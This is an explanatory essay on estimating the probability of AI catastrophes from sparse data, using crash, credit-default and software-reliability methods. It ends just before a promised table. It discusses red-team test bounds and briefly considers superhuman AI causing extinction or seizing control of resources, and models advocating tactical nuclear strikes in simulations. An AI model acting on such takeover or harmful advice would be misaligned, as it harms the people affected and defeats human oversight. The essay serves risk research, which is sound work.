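# Estimating the Probability of Unprecedented AI Catastrophes When Base Rates Are Sparse

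## Why an event that has never happened is hard to give a probability

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems do far more harm than in any AI incident so far. None has happened, but governments, insurers and AI companies still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one, and they want a probability to help them decide. The usual way to estimate a probability is to divide the number of failures by the number of tries. When there have been no failures, this gives a probability of zero, which nobody should trust. Bankers, safety engineers and the statisticians who study extreme events have all had to find other methods.

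Some AI risks can be estimated by counting. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel through June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. That is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had a little over 1,000. Waymo is measuring its own product, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, have also studied its crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones and reports a crash rate 68% lower for the driverless cars. In the same comparison, the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), which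 is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The 0.67 is a base rate, the frequency with which an event has occurred among comparable cases. These cases make up the reference class, which here is every mile that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Choosing the class requires care even with this much data. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing the San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would understate the human crash rate by a factor of more than three. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways, weight the human figures towards the districts where the cars drive, and raise the human count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

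Even this record has fewer events as the harm gets worse. Waymo has 0.01 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone per million miles, and in Los Angeles it has had none in 67 million miles. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. That zero doesn't prove that a Waymo car cannot kill anyone in Los Angeles, but we can still reason about the risk from the lesser crashes there, the serious ones in San Francisco and Phoenix, and the human record on the same streets.

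Analysts have no comparable cases from which to estimate how often an AI catastrophe happens. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that they face an even earlier problem with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because they cannot list everything that might go wrong. Someone testing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but does know what liver damage is, which laboratory test detects it and roughly how serious it is for a patient. With frontier AI, some harms have occurred, others have been imagined but not seen, and others nobody has thought of yet. Since probability theory assigns numbers to events that one can describe and tell apart, Carpenter and colleagues conclude that an analyst without such a list has little to assign numbers to.

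Giving an event a probability doesn't always seem to require listing the ways it could happen. "AI systems kill at least a million people before 2050" will turn out true or false, and one can assign it a probability without describing any scenario that leads to it. But an estimate built up scenario by scenario leaves out the scenarios nobody imagined, so it comes out too low by an amount that nobody can check. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem," the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. For a technology with a short past, this habit also lowers estimates.

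### Chance and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to separate two kinds of uncertainty. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Uncertainty about which face will land upwards is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance, while uncertainty about what is on the three unseen faces is epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance. You might extrapolate from the faces you have seen and estimate the probability of a star as 1/3. But it could be as low as 1/6, if none of the unseen faces has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all of them do. Lohn calls the lower bound belief and the upper bound plausibility.

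Rolling a die a thousand times gives a good estimate of the probability of each face. Lohn thinks cyber intrusions are a little like this, because they happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. There are no repeated observations of AI catastrophes, and experiments on today's systems answer only part of the question. Lohn gives the example of a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That figure describes the models' behaviour in the simulation fairly well, but it doesn't show how real crises will unfold or how far the people in charge would defer to a model's advice, and the outcome would depend on both.

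Suppose Anna thinks each unseen face of the die is as likely as not to have a star. This is her prior, the probability distribution she holds before seeing new data, and it gives a 5/12 chance, or about 42%, of a star on the next roll. She then turns over a fourth face and finds it blank. Her posterior, the distribution she holds after updating on that observation, gives 1/3. Ben was sure from the start that all the unseen faces were blank, so his estimate stays at 1/6. The observation has brought their estimates closer, but Anna's is still twice Ben's, and it will take more faces to close the gap. There are few observations to update on for an AI catastrophe, so people's estimates stay close to their priors.

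### Event, threshold and horizon

Estimating a probability requires first defining the event, the severity above which it counts, and the date by which it must happen. Changing any of these can change the estimate a lot, and fields that have data show how much.

The number of crashes depends on how severe a crash must be to count. The IIHS researchers began with 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was engaged. When they kept only those serious enough that a driver would probably have had to report them to the police, 22% remained. The choice of threshold can even reverse a finding. Axios reports that the IIHS team found Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers in Austin, though the researchers called the sample small. Waymo's count of injury crashes there is 84% below the human benchmark. The two counts also cover different amounts of driving, so the threshold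 is not the only difference between them.

What counts as the event is no more obvious. For a bond investor the event is default, and S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) reports 145 corporate defaults in 2024. But 59% of these were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company swaps its debt for something worth materially less than it had promised. S&P's analysts treat such a swap as a default, but an analyst who did not would have counted about 59 defaults.

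The estimate also depends on the time horizon. In every year from 1981 to 2024, no company with S&P's top rating, AAA, defaulted within the year. Over five years, the average default rate is 0.34%, according to S&P Global. The companies that defaulted had lost the top rating before the year in which they failed, so the one-year rates for AAA companies don't include them.

Bank regulators settle all this by rule. Under the rules of the Basel Committee, the body of supervisors that sets international standards for banks, a borrower defaults when the bank thinks it unlikely to pay in full, or when it is more than 90 days late on a material debt. The probability of default (PD) is the chance of this happening within one year. American terrorism insurers are given even more detailed scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a question that a federal programme put to insurers in 2024, about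 a car bomb with 15,000 curies of caesium-137 that goes off at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday at a named street corner in Atlanta, in a wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour. The programme asked for their losses, not a probability, and the more exactly a scenario is described, the smaller the share of the total risk it covers.

Estimates for AI are rarely so well specified, and they vary widely. Lohn cites a study in which a group of "skeptics" put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher. Yet Lohn calls the event an existential catastrophe in one place and extinction in another, and the first term is broader because it usually includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. The time horizon also affects how large such numbers seem. At a constant yearly risk over the 74 years to 2100, 25% is about 0.39% a year. That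 lies between the average yearly default rates of companies that S&P rates BBB (0.14%), the lowest investment grade, and BB (0.56%), the highest junk grade. The skeptics' 0.1% is roughly one chance in 74,000 a year. Few people expect the risk to stay constant while the systems keep changing, so these yearly figures are useful mainly for comparing sizes.

### The same problem in banking

Banks have to assign a probability of default to every borrower, including those that never seem to default. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, point out that the better rating grades may go many years without a default, as may whole portfolios of loans to governments, loans to other banks, or specialised lending to a few large borrowers. In these low-default portfolios, defaults are too few for their frequency to be a reliable measure of the risk.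 Insurance companies, for instance, had gone four years without a default when S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Financial Services Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) came out.

Reading such a record literally can be misleading. From 1981 to 1998, no company rated AA, S&P's second-highest grade, defaulted within a year. An analyst estimating the probability of default from those eighteen years alone would have put it at zero, but the rate was 0.17% in 1999. It returned to zero for the next eight years, then rose to 0.38% in 2008.

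A bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) feeds into the formula for how much capital it must hold against a loan, so a PD of zero would let it hold none. When banks asked what to do, supervisors answered with the Basel Committee's *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005), and the Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) keeps the same advice. Supervisors consider a simple calculation from past losses too unreliable to serve as the basis of a PD. They suggest that banks pool their data with other banks, merge neighbouring grades such as AAA, AA and A, use periods longer than a year, or study how borrowers migrate between ratings. If the estimate is still too unreliable, a bank can use its upper bound instead. In general, the worse the data, the larger the margin of conservatism a bank must add. The Committee's *IRB approach*, in the version that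 takes effect in November 2028, also sets a minimum PD of 0.05% for all borrowers except governments. This minimum is a capital rule and gives no information about any particular borrower.

The refusal to accept an estimate of zero carries over to AI, and so does the principle that poor data call for a wider margin. The methods for making up for missing defaults are harder to copy, because nearly all of them borrow defaults from another bank, a lower grade or an earlier decade. The Basel rules require default probabilities to be grounded in historical experience and not in judgement alone. At least one data source must go back five years or more and include good and bad years, and the borrowers and lending standards in the data must resemble today's. An estimate for AI catastrophe would fail all of these tests, because no type of AI system has yet caused a catastrophe and systems from five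 years ago are a poor match for current ones.

### What an estimator has to do

Someone who wants a number anyway has to find a starting point, update it on the available evidence, and state how uncertain the result remains. Methods that other fields use for rare events each help with part of this. A long enough record without the event makes high probabilities hard to believe, which sets an upper bound, though that bound never reaches zero. In transition studies, analysts count smaller moves that happen often enough to measure, such as a credit downgrade from AA to A, and chain them together to estimate the probability of a fall from a high rating to default, which is rarely observed. Pluto and Tasche note that the chain still needs some actual defaults at its lower end. In tail extrapolation, analysts measure how quickly past losses become rarer as they grow and extend that trend beyond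 the largest loss on record, assuming it still holds there.

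## What a record without failures can show

An upper bound on the failure rate can be calculated from a clean record using only the number of tries. Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation on 100 patients without a death. If the true death rate were 10%, the chance that all 100 patients survive would be 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. If it were 1%, the chance would be 37%, so the clean record would not be surprising.

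To put this generally, suppose that each of n trials fails with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the others. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The estimator picks a confidence level γ, for instance 95%, and rejects every value of p under which a clean record would turn up less than 1 − γ of the time, here 5%. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 1 − γ, and so

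p ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n).

The right-hand side is the upper confidence bound, which for the surgeon is 2.95% at the 95% level. The level describes the method, not this one surgeon. Bounds computed this way are at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

At the 95% level, the bound is about 3/n when p is small. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided they have more than 30 patients. They credit the rule to Hanley, who published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" with Lippman-Hand in 1983.

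If each of the last ten years counts as one trial for an AI catastrophe, ten years without one exclude, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above 25.9%. The rule of three would give 30%, because ten trials are too few for the approximation to be accurate. Even if the probability were 25% a year, there would be about a one in eighteen chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. Excluding probabilities above 1% a year would take 299 years without a catastrophe, and excluding those above one in a million per trial would take about three million trials without one.

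### What counts as a trial

Dividing the record into shorter periods does not improve the bound. Ten years without a failure give a bound of 26% a year. Counted as 120 months, the same record gives a bound of 2.5% a month, which compounds to the same 26% a year. Over a future period as long as the record, the bound on the chance of at least one failure is always 95%, whether the estimator counts in years or in seconds.

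Counting by use can even make the bound worse. Suppose each use of an AI system carries a chance of catastrophe, and use doubles every year. Next year's use will then be about as large as all use so far, and the 95% bound for next year alone rises from 26% to about 95%. The bound is this high because a clean record rules out little when the future holds more trials than the past, and it is not a forecast.

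The method works better where many trials can be run easily. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and the same result there would lower the bound to one in 701. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers. Ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000, which is more than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the feasible maximum.

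Kaur also considers how much a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or half that. After 520 clean prompts, the evaluator should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. A single harmful answer would have raised it to about 61%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the clean run lowers the probability of the higher rate to about 7% and is stronger evidence than one harmful answer would be. Kaur uses these results against critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless, arguing that benchmarks are informative about common harms but fall short by orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

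All of this assumes that the evaluator has counted the trials correctly. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each adapted to the model's last reply, as a single trial. In Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many of those were bad, so we don't know the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a 2026 paper, the estimated failure rate of a small Google model started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of repeats of the same prompts. This isn't surprising, because five clean answers to one prompt give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate for that prompt.

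The trials must also resemble the situation that the estimate is for, because a clean result bounds the harm rate only on the kind of prompt tested. Kaur points out that if harm is concentrated in requests that users often make but the test almost never includes, the test puts no limit on the harm rate in use. Applying the bound to real use therefore requires defending the assumption that the two sets of prompts are alike. A fixed list of cases is especially weak in this respect. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an audit of five leading entries in a programming competition, some of which people with little background had built using AI coding agents. All five passed the twelve scored cases, and all five failed on other inputs from the same generator. Even if the twelve cases are treated as random draws, passing all of them gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on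 the failure rate.

### Borrowing a record from riskier borrowers

A bank with a low-default portfolio can apply the bound to each rating grade separately, but the best grades may have so few borrowers that their bounds are implausibly high. In an example from Pluto and Tasche, a portfolio has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and no defaults in a year. Grade A alone has a 90% bound of 2.28%, three times that of grade C, although A is supposed to be the safest. Pluto and Tasche avoid this problem with a method they call "most prudent estimation."

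The method assumes only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly, so that their probabilities of default satisfy p_A ≤ p_B ≤ p_C. For any p_A, a year without defaults is most likely if p_B and p_C are equal to p_A, because they can't be lower. All 800 borrowers then have the same probability of default, and the chance that none defaults is (1 − p_A)^800. Requiring this chance to be at least 10% gives an upper bound on p_A of 0.29%.

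For grade B, the estimator can no longer use the borrowers in A, because they may be much safer and their lack of defaults would prove little about B. The 700 borrowers in B and C give a bound of 0.33%. Grade C has no riskier grade to draw on, so its own 300 borrowers give a bound of 0.76%.

| Grade | Borrowers | Borrowers that count towards the bound | 50% bound | 90% bound | 95% bound | 90% bound from the grade alone |
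|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 0.09% | 0.29% | 0.37% | 2.28% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.10% | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.23% | 0.76% | 0.99% | 0.76% |

Grade A's bound falls the most, by a factor of eight, but defaults in other grades can also raise it. When Pluto and Tasche suppose two defaults in B and one in C, the 90% bound for A rises from 0.29% to 0.83%, although nobody in A has defaulted.

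When no grade has any defaults, the data can't show whether the ranking is right, because they fit any order equally well. If A were really the riskiest grade, the bound for A would be 2.28% again. Once a few defaults occur, they can contradict the ranking, for example if B has two and C has none. Pluto and Tasche leave open how many defaults it would take to prove the ranking wrong, and expect that expert judgement will have to settle some of these questions.

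### What a ranking of AI systems would have to establish

If a new AI model is less safe than an older one, the older model's long record can't lower the bound on the new model's risk, though developers are similarly tempted to pool the two. Suppose the old model has had 10 million sessions and the new one 10,000, with no catastrophe from either. Both records count toward the old model's 95% bound, which is about 3 in 10 million per session. Only the new model's own record counts toward its bound, which is 3 in 10,000, a thousand times higher.

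The method applies a riskier system's record to a safer one, but not the reverse. This is the wrong direction for the systems people worry about most, which are usually the newest and most capable and so are in the position of grade C. To apply an older model's record to a new one, the developer would have to show that the new model is no more likely to cause a catastrophe, which is most of what people wanted to find out.

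The ranking has to order systems by the probability of the catastrophe itself, with the same severity threshold and the same kind of trial for each. It also has to hold in the settings where people will use the systems, since a model with access to tools or other models may rank differently from the same model in a chat window. A ranking by capability is not a risk ranking in either direction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper, draws on safety-critical engineering fields and concludes that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one very reliable within its limits. A ranking by minor failures would work only if systems that often make small mistakes were also more likely to cause a disaster.

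Banks can check their rankings on portfolios where borrowers do default, and companies that S&P rates lower have defaulted more often. For AI catastrophes, there are no failures to check a ranking against. Engineers had the same problem with ordinary software long before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask whether, and how closely, building a system that lands an aircraft automatically resembles building one that passes the pilot's commands to the wings by computer. They answer that no convincing measure of similarity exists.

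Researchers on driverless cars have studied how much safe driving before a software update proves about the car afterward, which is closer to the question about new AI models. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), one line of work counts the old record by assuming that the update was an improvement. Pluto and Tasche assume the same ordering for borrowers. The engineers have to justify this assumption by some means other than the record.

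### The Bayesian version

Someone who has to make a decision usually wants a probability distribution for p, which requires a prior and which a confidence bound doesn't provide. A convenient prior for a probability is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Updating adds the number of failures to a and the number of successes to b, so after k failures in n trials, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior.

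*Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) proves that, for independent defaults, the upper confidence bounds are also quantiles of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) posterior, which comes from a prior with density 1/(1 − p). With no failures, the posterior density is n(1 − p)^(n−1), so the probability that the true value lies below x is 1 − (1 − x)^n. Setting this equal to γ gives the same formula for the bound. Someone who holds this prior can therefore say that p lies below the 95% bound with 95% probability.

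Tasche calls the prior conservative because it puts more weight on high probabilities than on low ones, but it is only slightly conservative in the range that matters for lending. Compared with a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its density is 1% higher at a default probability of 1% and twice as high at 50%.

The mean of the posterior is the natural single estimate. With a uniform prior it is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession, and with Tasche's conservative prior it is (k + 1)/(n + 1). Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which the statistician Harold Jeffreys designed so that it would not matter whether one works with probabilities or with some rescaling of them, such as odds. It puts more weight close to 0 and close to 1, and its posterior mean is (k + ½)/(n + 1). Applied to ten years without an AI catastrophe,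 the three priors give these annual probabilities:

| Prior | Posterior | Median | Mean | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 10.5) | 2.2% | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| Uniform (Laplace) | Beta(1, 11) | 6.1% | 1/12, or 8.3% | 23.8% |
| Conservative (Tasche) | Beta(1, 10) | 6.7% | 1/11, or 9.1% | 25.9% |

All three priors are supposed to represent something like ignorance, but the Jeffreys prior's mean is half the conservative prior's. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes the general problem that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when the event has not yet happened.

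Littlewood and Strigini also get 1/11, by a different method. They assume failures occur at a constant unknown rate, and use a prior that in effect makes all rates equally plausible. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). Ten years without failure thus give a 10/11 chance that the next year has none, and an even chance that the next ten have none. Such a prior works badly over a long horizon. For the 74 years to 2100, the formula gives a 10/84 chance (about 12%) of no AI catastrophe, and so an 88% chance of at least one. Very little of that 88% comes from evidence. The prior gave serious weight to rates of 10% or 20% a year, and ten years without failure are too few to remove that weight.

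### Two complaints from bankers

Tasche reports that bankers find the estimates from Pluto and Tasche's method too conservative and the choice of confidence level arbitrary. Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, also mentions dissatisfaction among practitioners. Many use the method anyway, perhaps because Britain's financial regulator for a time required firms to base such estimates on the upper end of a confidence interval and let them choose the interval.

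In Tasche's example, the bound depends heavily on the confidence level. One of 1,000 borrowers has defaulted, an observed rate of 0.1%. The upper bound on the default probability is 0.17% at 50% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.47% at 95%. Statisticians normally use 95%, but a bank that priced its loans for a 0.47% default rate would be charging for nearly five times the defaults it has seen.

In their original paper, Pluto and Tasche conceded that the estimates "might seem rather high at first sight" but thought them reasonable given how little information there was. They recommended moderate confidence levels because the usual alternative, an average of past default rates, has a comparable chance of falling below the true value, which makes it hard to justify a much stricter standard for their method. To lower the estimates, they also suggested scaling them all by the same factor so that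 the portfolio's average equals the bound for the whole portfolio. In the example without defaults, this reduces the 90% figures for the three grades to 0.17%, 0.20% and 0.45%.

Tasche's later reply is to do without the confidence level altogether and use the posterior mean under a uniform prior. For the 1,000 borrowers that is 0.20%, and the conservative prior gives practically the same. When defaults are independent, the mean tends to fall between the 50% and 75% bounds, which Tasche takes as a sign that levels in that range are plausible. (When they are correlated, it lies higher.)

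For a bank with a thousand borrowers this is a good answer, and the choice of prior hardly matters. A uniform prior that excludes default probabilities above 10%, or even above 2.5%, still gives 0.20%. With 125 borrowers and one default the prior starts to matter, and the cap at 2.5% lowers the estimate from 1.57% to 1.18%. With only ten years of data, the prior matters more than anything else. A uniform prior over annual probabilities from 0 to 10% has a mean of 5%, and ten years without a failure lower it to 4.1%. A uniform prior from 0 to 1% has a mean of 0.5%, and the same ten years lower it to 0.49%. Tasche has removed the arbitrary confidence level, but for records this short the choice of prior is equally arbitrary and harder to notice.

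There are also arguments against deliberately overestimating risk at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds may backfire when used in further calculations, and advises analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative" and use a prior that reflects what they know. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several rule-of-three bounds. Multiplying such bounds along a chain of events that leads to an AI catastrophe would therefore compound the pessimism and produce a number with an unknown confidence level.

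### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft software is an extreme case of this problem. A civil airliner's critical systems are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing would take three billion hours without a failure.

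Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

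Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the required testing time nearly enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the program's expected time to its next failure after 40 failures and fixes, and 70 times after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity, so testers have to watch the program run for a long time again. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), restarting the test after a fix and ignoring the earlier runs is less cautious than counting the failure and assuming that the fix changed nothing.

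Extrapolating from a feasible amount of testing is also risky. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output, so that the system fails only if two versions go wrong at once. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the versions share some weakness, the real rate of joint failures might be one in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure in either case, even though the risks differ by a factor of a thousand. An AI developer who relies on several safeguards not failing together faces the same problem.

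Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that a tester can run quickly. A program that handles one input a day in service and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only 1.32 years of testing. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. A language model looks more promising, since testers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for users to type, which is why Kaur can consider 100,000 prompts. But a person or an automated system has to judge every answer. A catastrophe would also probably involve many steps and the reactions of people and institutions, which testers can't run at high speed.

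Confidence that testing cannot provide has to come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system must have an even chance of running a million hours without failure, but can be tested for only a thousand, one must essentially believe that it meets the requirement before the test starts. A good history with the same development method doesn't justify such a belief. If a method has produced n safe systems out of n, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being safe. After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of being unsafe, and Littlewood and Strigini think this is probably optimistic, because the next system is never quite like the others. Adding a long clean test to a good history helps, but not dramatically. The industry has partly accepted these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC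 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Researchers on driverless cars have taken up this work using conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor specifies only the part of a prior they can defend, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below a certain level. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study, notes that earlier versions of the method were for systems whose records have no failures, such as nuclear reactor protection. AI-driven cars do fail on the road, so the study extends the method to records that contain failures.

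*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a newer use, in which a company deploys its cars in stages. At each stage, the record so far gives a lower bound on the chance of getting through the next limited stretch without a failure, and the company expands only as far as that bound justifies. The company never has to claim a one in a billion failure rate, and an early failure happens while few cars are on the road. With AI more generally, this approach protects people only to the extent that a failure at a small scale stays small. If a limited release of a system could cause a catastrophe, the risk is already present in the first stage, when the company would be relying entirely on its prior.

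## Choosing a starting probability from comparison classes

When the record is short, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that Bayes' rule can't supply the prior, because the rule only updates an existing probability.

A starting probability can come from reference classes that the event fits loosely, such as past inventions that frightened people, or animals that had to live alongside a more intelligent species. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, and defends the approach by citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. They thought that an estimate from comparable cases is much more likely to be realistic than one built from the details of the case at hand.

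### Species, inventions and car recalls

Freitas-Groff asks how likely superhuman AGI is to cause human extinction, and what share of the resources now available to humans it would come to control. For extinction within fifty years, five reference classes give these rates:

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Lowest to highest | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
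| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out because of humans or other new arrivals | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | No extinctions so far, combined with a Jeffreys prior | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | Recalls, drug withdrawals, deaths from defects | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI incidents | Deaths so far, extrapolated to eight billion | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
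| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, biological attacks and others | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The rate for the species class depends heavily on which species it includes. About half of all species of megafauna, meaning very large animals, died out after humans spread across the world, so the rate is 50% if humans are the reference class. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have not driven anything extinct, so the average rate for great apes is 6.25%. Averaging over the roughly 450 species of primate lowers the rate to 0.11%. All three figures are based on the same extinctions, and the choice among them depends on whether superhuman AGI resembles humans in particular or intelligent newcomers in general.

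The estimate also depends on an assumption about how fast an AI would act, which nobody knows. Humans took tens of thousands of years to do this damage. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to a biological pace, at which an AI would do almost no harm in fifty years, and half to a pace set by the amount of computation, at which it would do all of the damage within fifty years.

The weights across classes are also a matter of judgement. Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, lowers them where two estimates largely duplicate each other, and sometimes adjusts the weights by intuition. The species class gets the most weight because arguments that AI is dangerous are mostly about intelligence, so they should also apply to intelligent animals. Known extinction threats get the next most, and the remaining classes get far less. Freitas-Groff calls the extrapolation from AI incidents uninformative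 because none of the curves fitted to deaths from those incidents passes a goodness-of-fit test.

These choices give a prior for AGI-caused extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The ordinary mean is about 4%, and the geometric mean is about 0.03%. The largest estimates dominate an ordinary mean, while a geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, so one tiny estimate can lower it greatly. (Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value before taking the geometric mean, which is why it is higher than the ordinary mean for AI incidents.) Someone who accepted every class, rate and weight would still have to choose between two averages that differ more than a hundredfold.

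Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side argues from the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many classes to choose from but thinks comparing them is still informative, because it shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a given probability. An extinction probability well above 10% requires relying on what humans did to the megafauna, while one in 100,000 requires treating AI like asteroids and exploding stars. Freitas-Groff thinks asteroids and exploding stars are probably too low a benchmark, because they have no goals and a superhuman AI might.

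The same method gives a probability between 5% and 60% for control over resources, with a mean of roughly 16% to 26%. The comparison classes here include governments and corporations, which Freitas-Groff treats as superhuman intelligences made of people. I'd be more careful with this result than with the extinction result.

The set of comparisons mixes different quantities, including US government spending as a share of GDP (44%), the share of people who are citizens of some state (99.9%), and the chance that a major invention transforms society. None of them measures how often anything has taken control from people who wanted to keep it.

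### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates when somebody will build AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. Building AGI is not itself a catastrophe, but it has never happened either, so the estimator also has no past cases to count. Davidson uses reference classes more sparingly, to set one number in a formula that is then updated on the absence of AGI so far.

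Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort goes into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. Under Laplace's rule, after 64 years without success, this person should assign a probability of 1/66 to AGI in the next year and 20% to AGI by the end of 2036. But the rule also implies that the field's founders should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years (99% if they had counted in months), even though ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly.

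People make a similar mistake without any formula when they treat knowing little about an event as a reason to think it fairly likely. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and, wanting to be humble, puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is around one in 14,000.

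Davidson's remedy is to let the estimator choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first try, before any failures. The trial definition says what counts as a try, and the start date says when to begin counting. The fourth input, the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly the estimator holds the first-trial probability. It acts like successes imagined before the record began, and the more there are, the less each real failure matters. With one virtual success, the estimate after n empty trials is

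1/(n + 1/f).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is 1/2. In general it takes 1/f quiet trials to halve the estimate, so a low starting probability hardly moves. Here is what the formula gives for the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, if a trial is a year:

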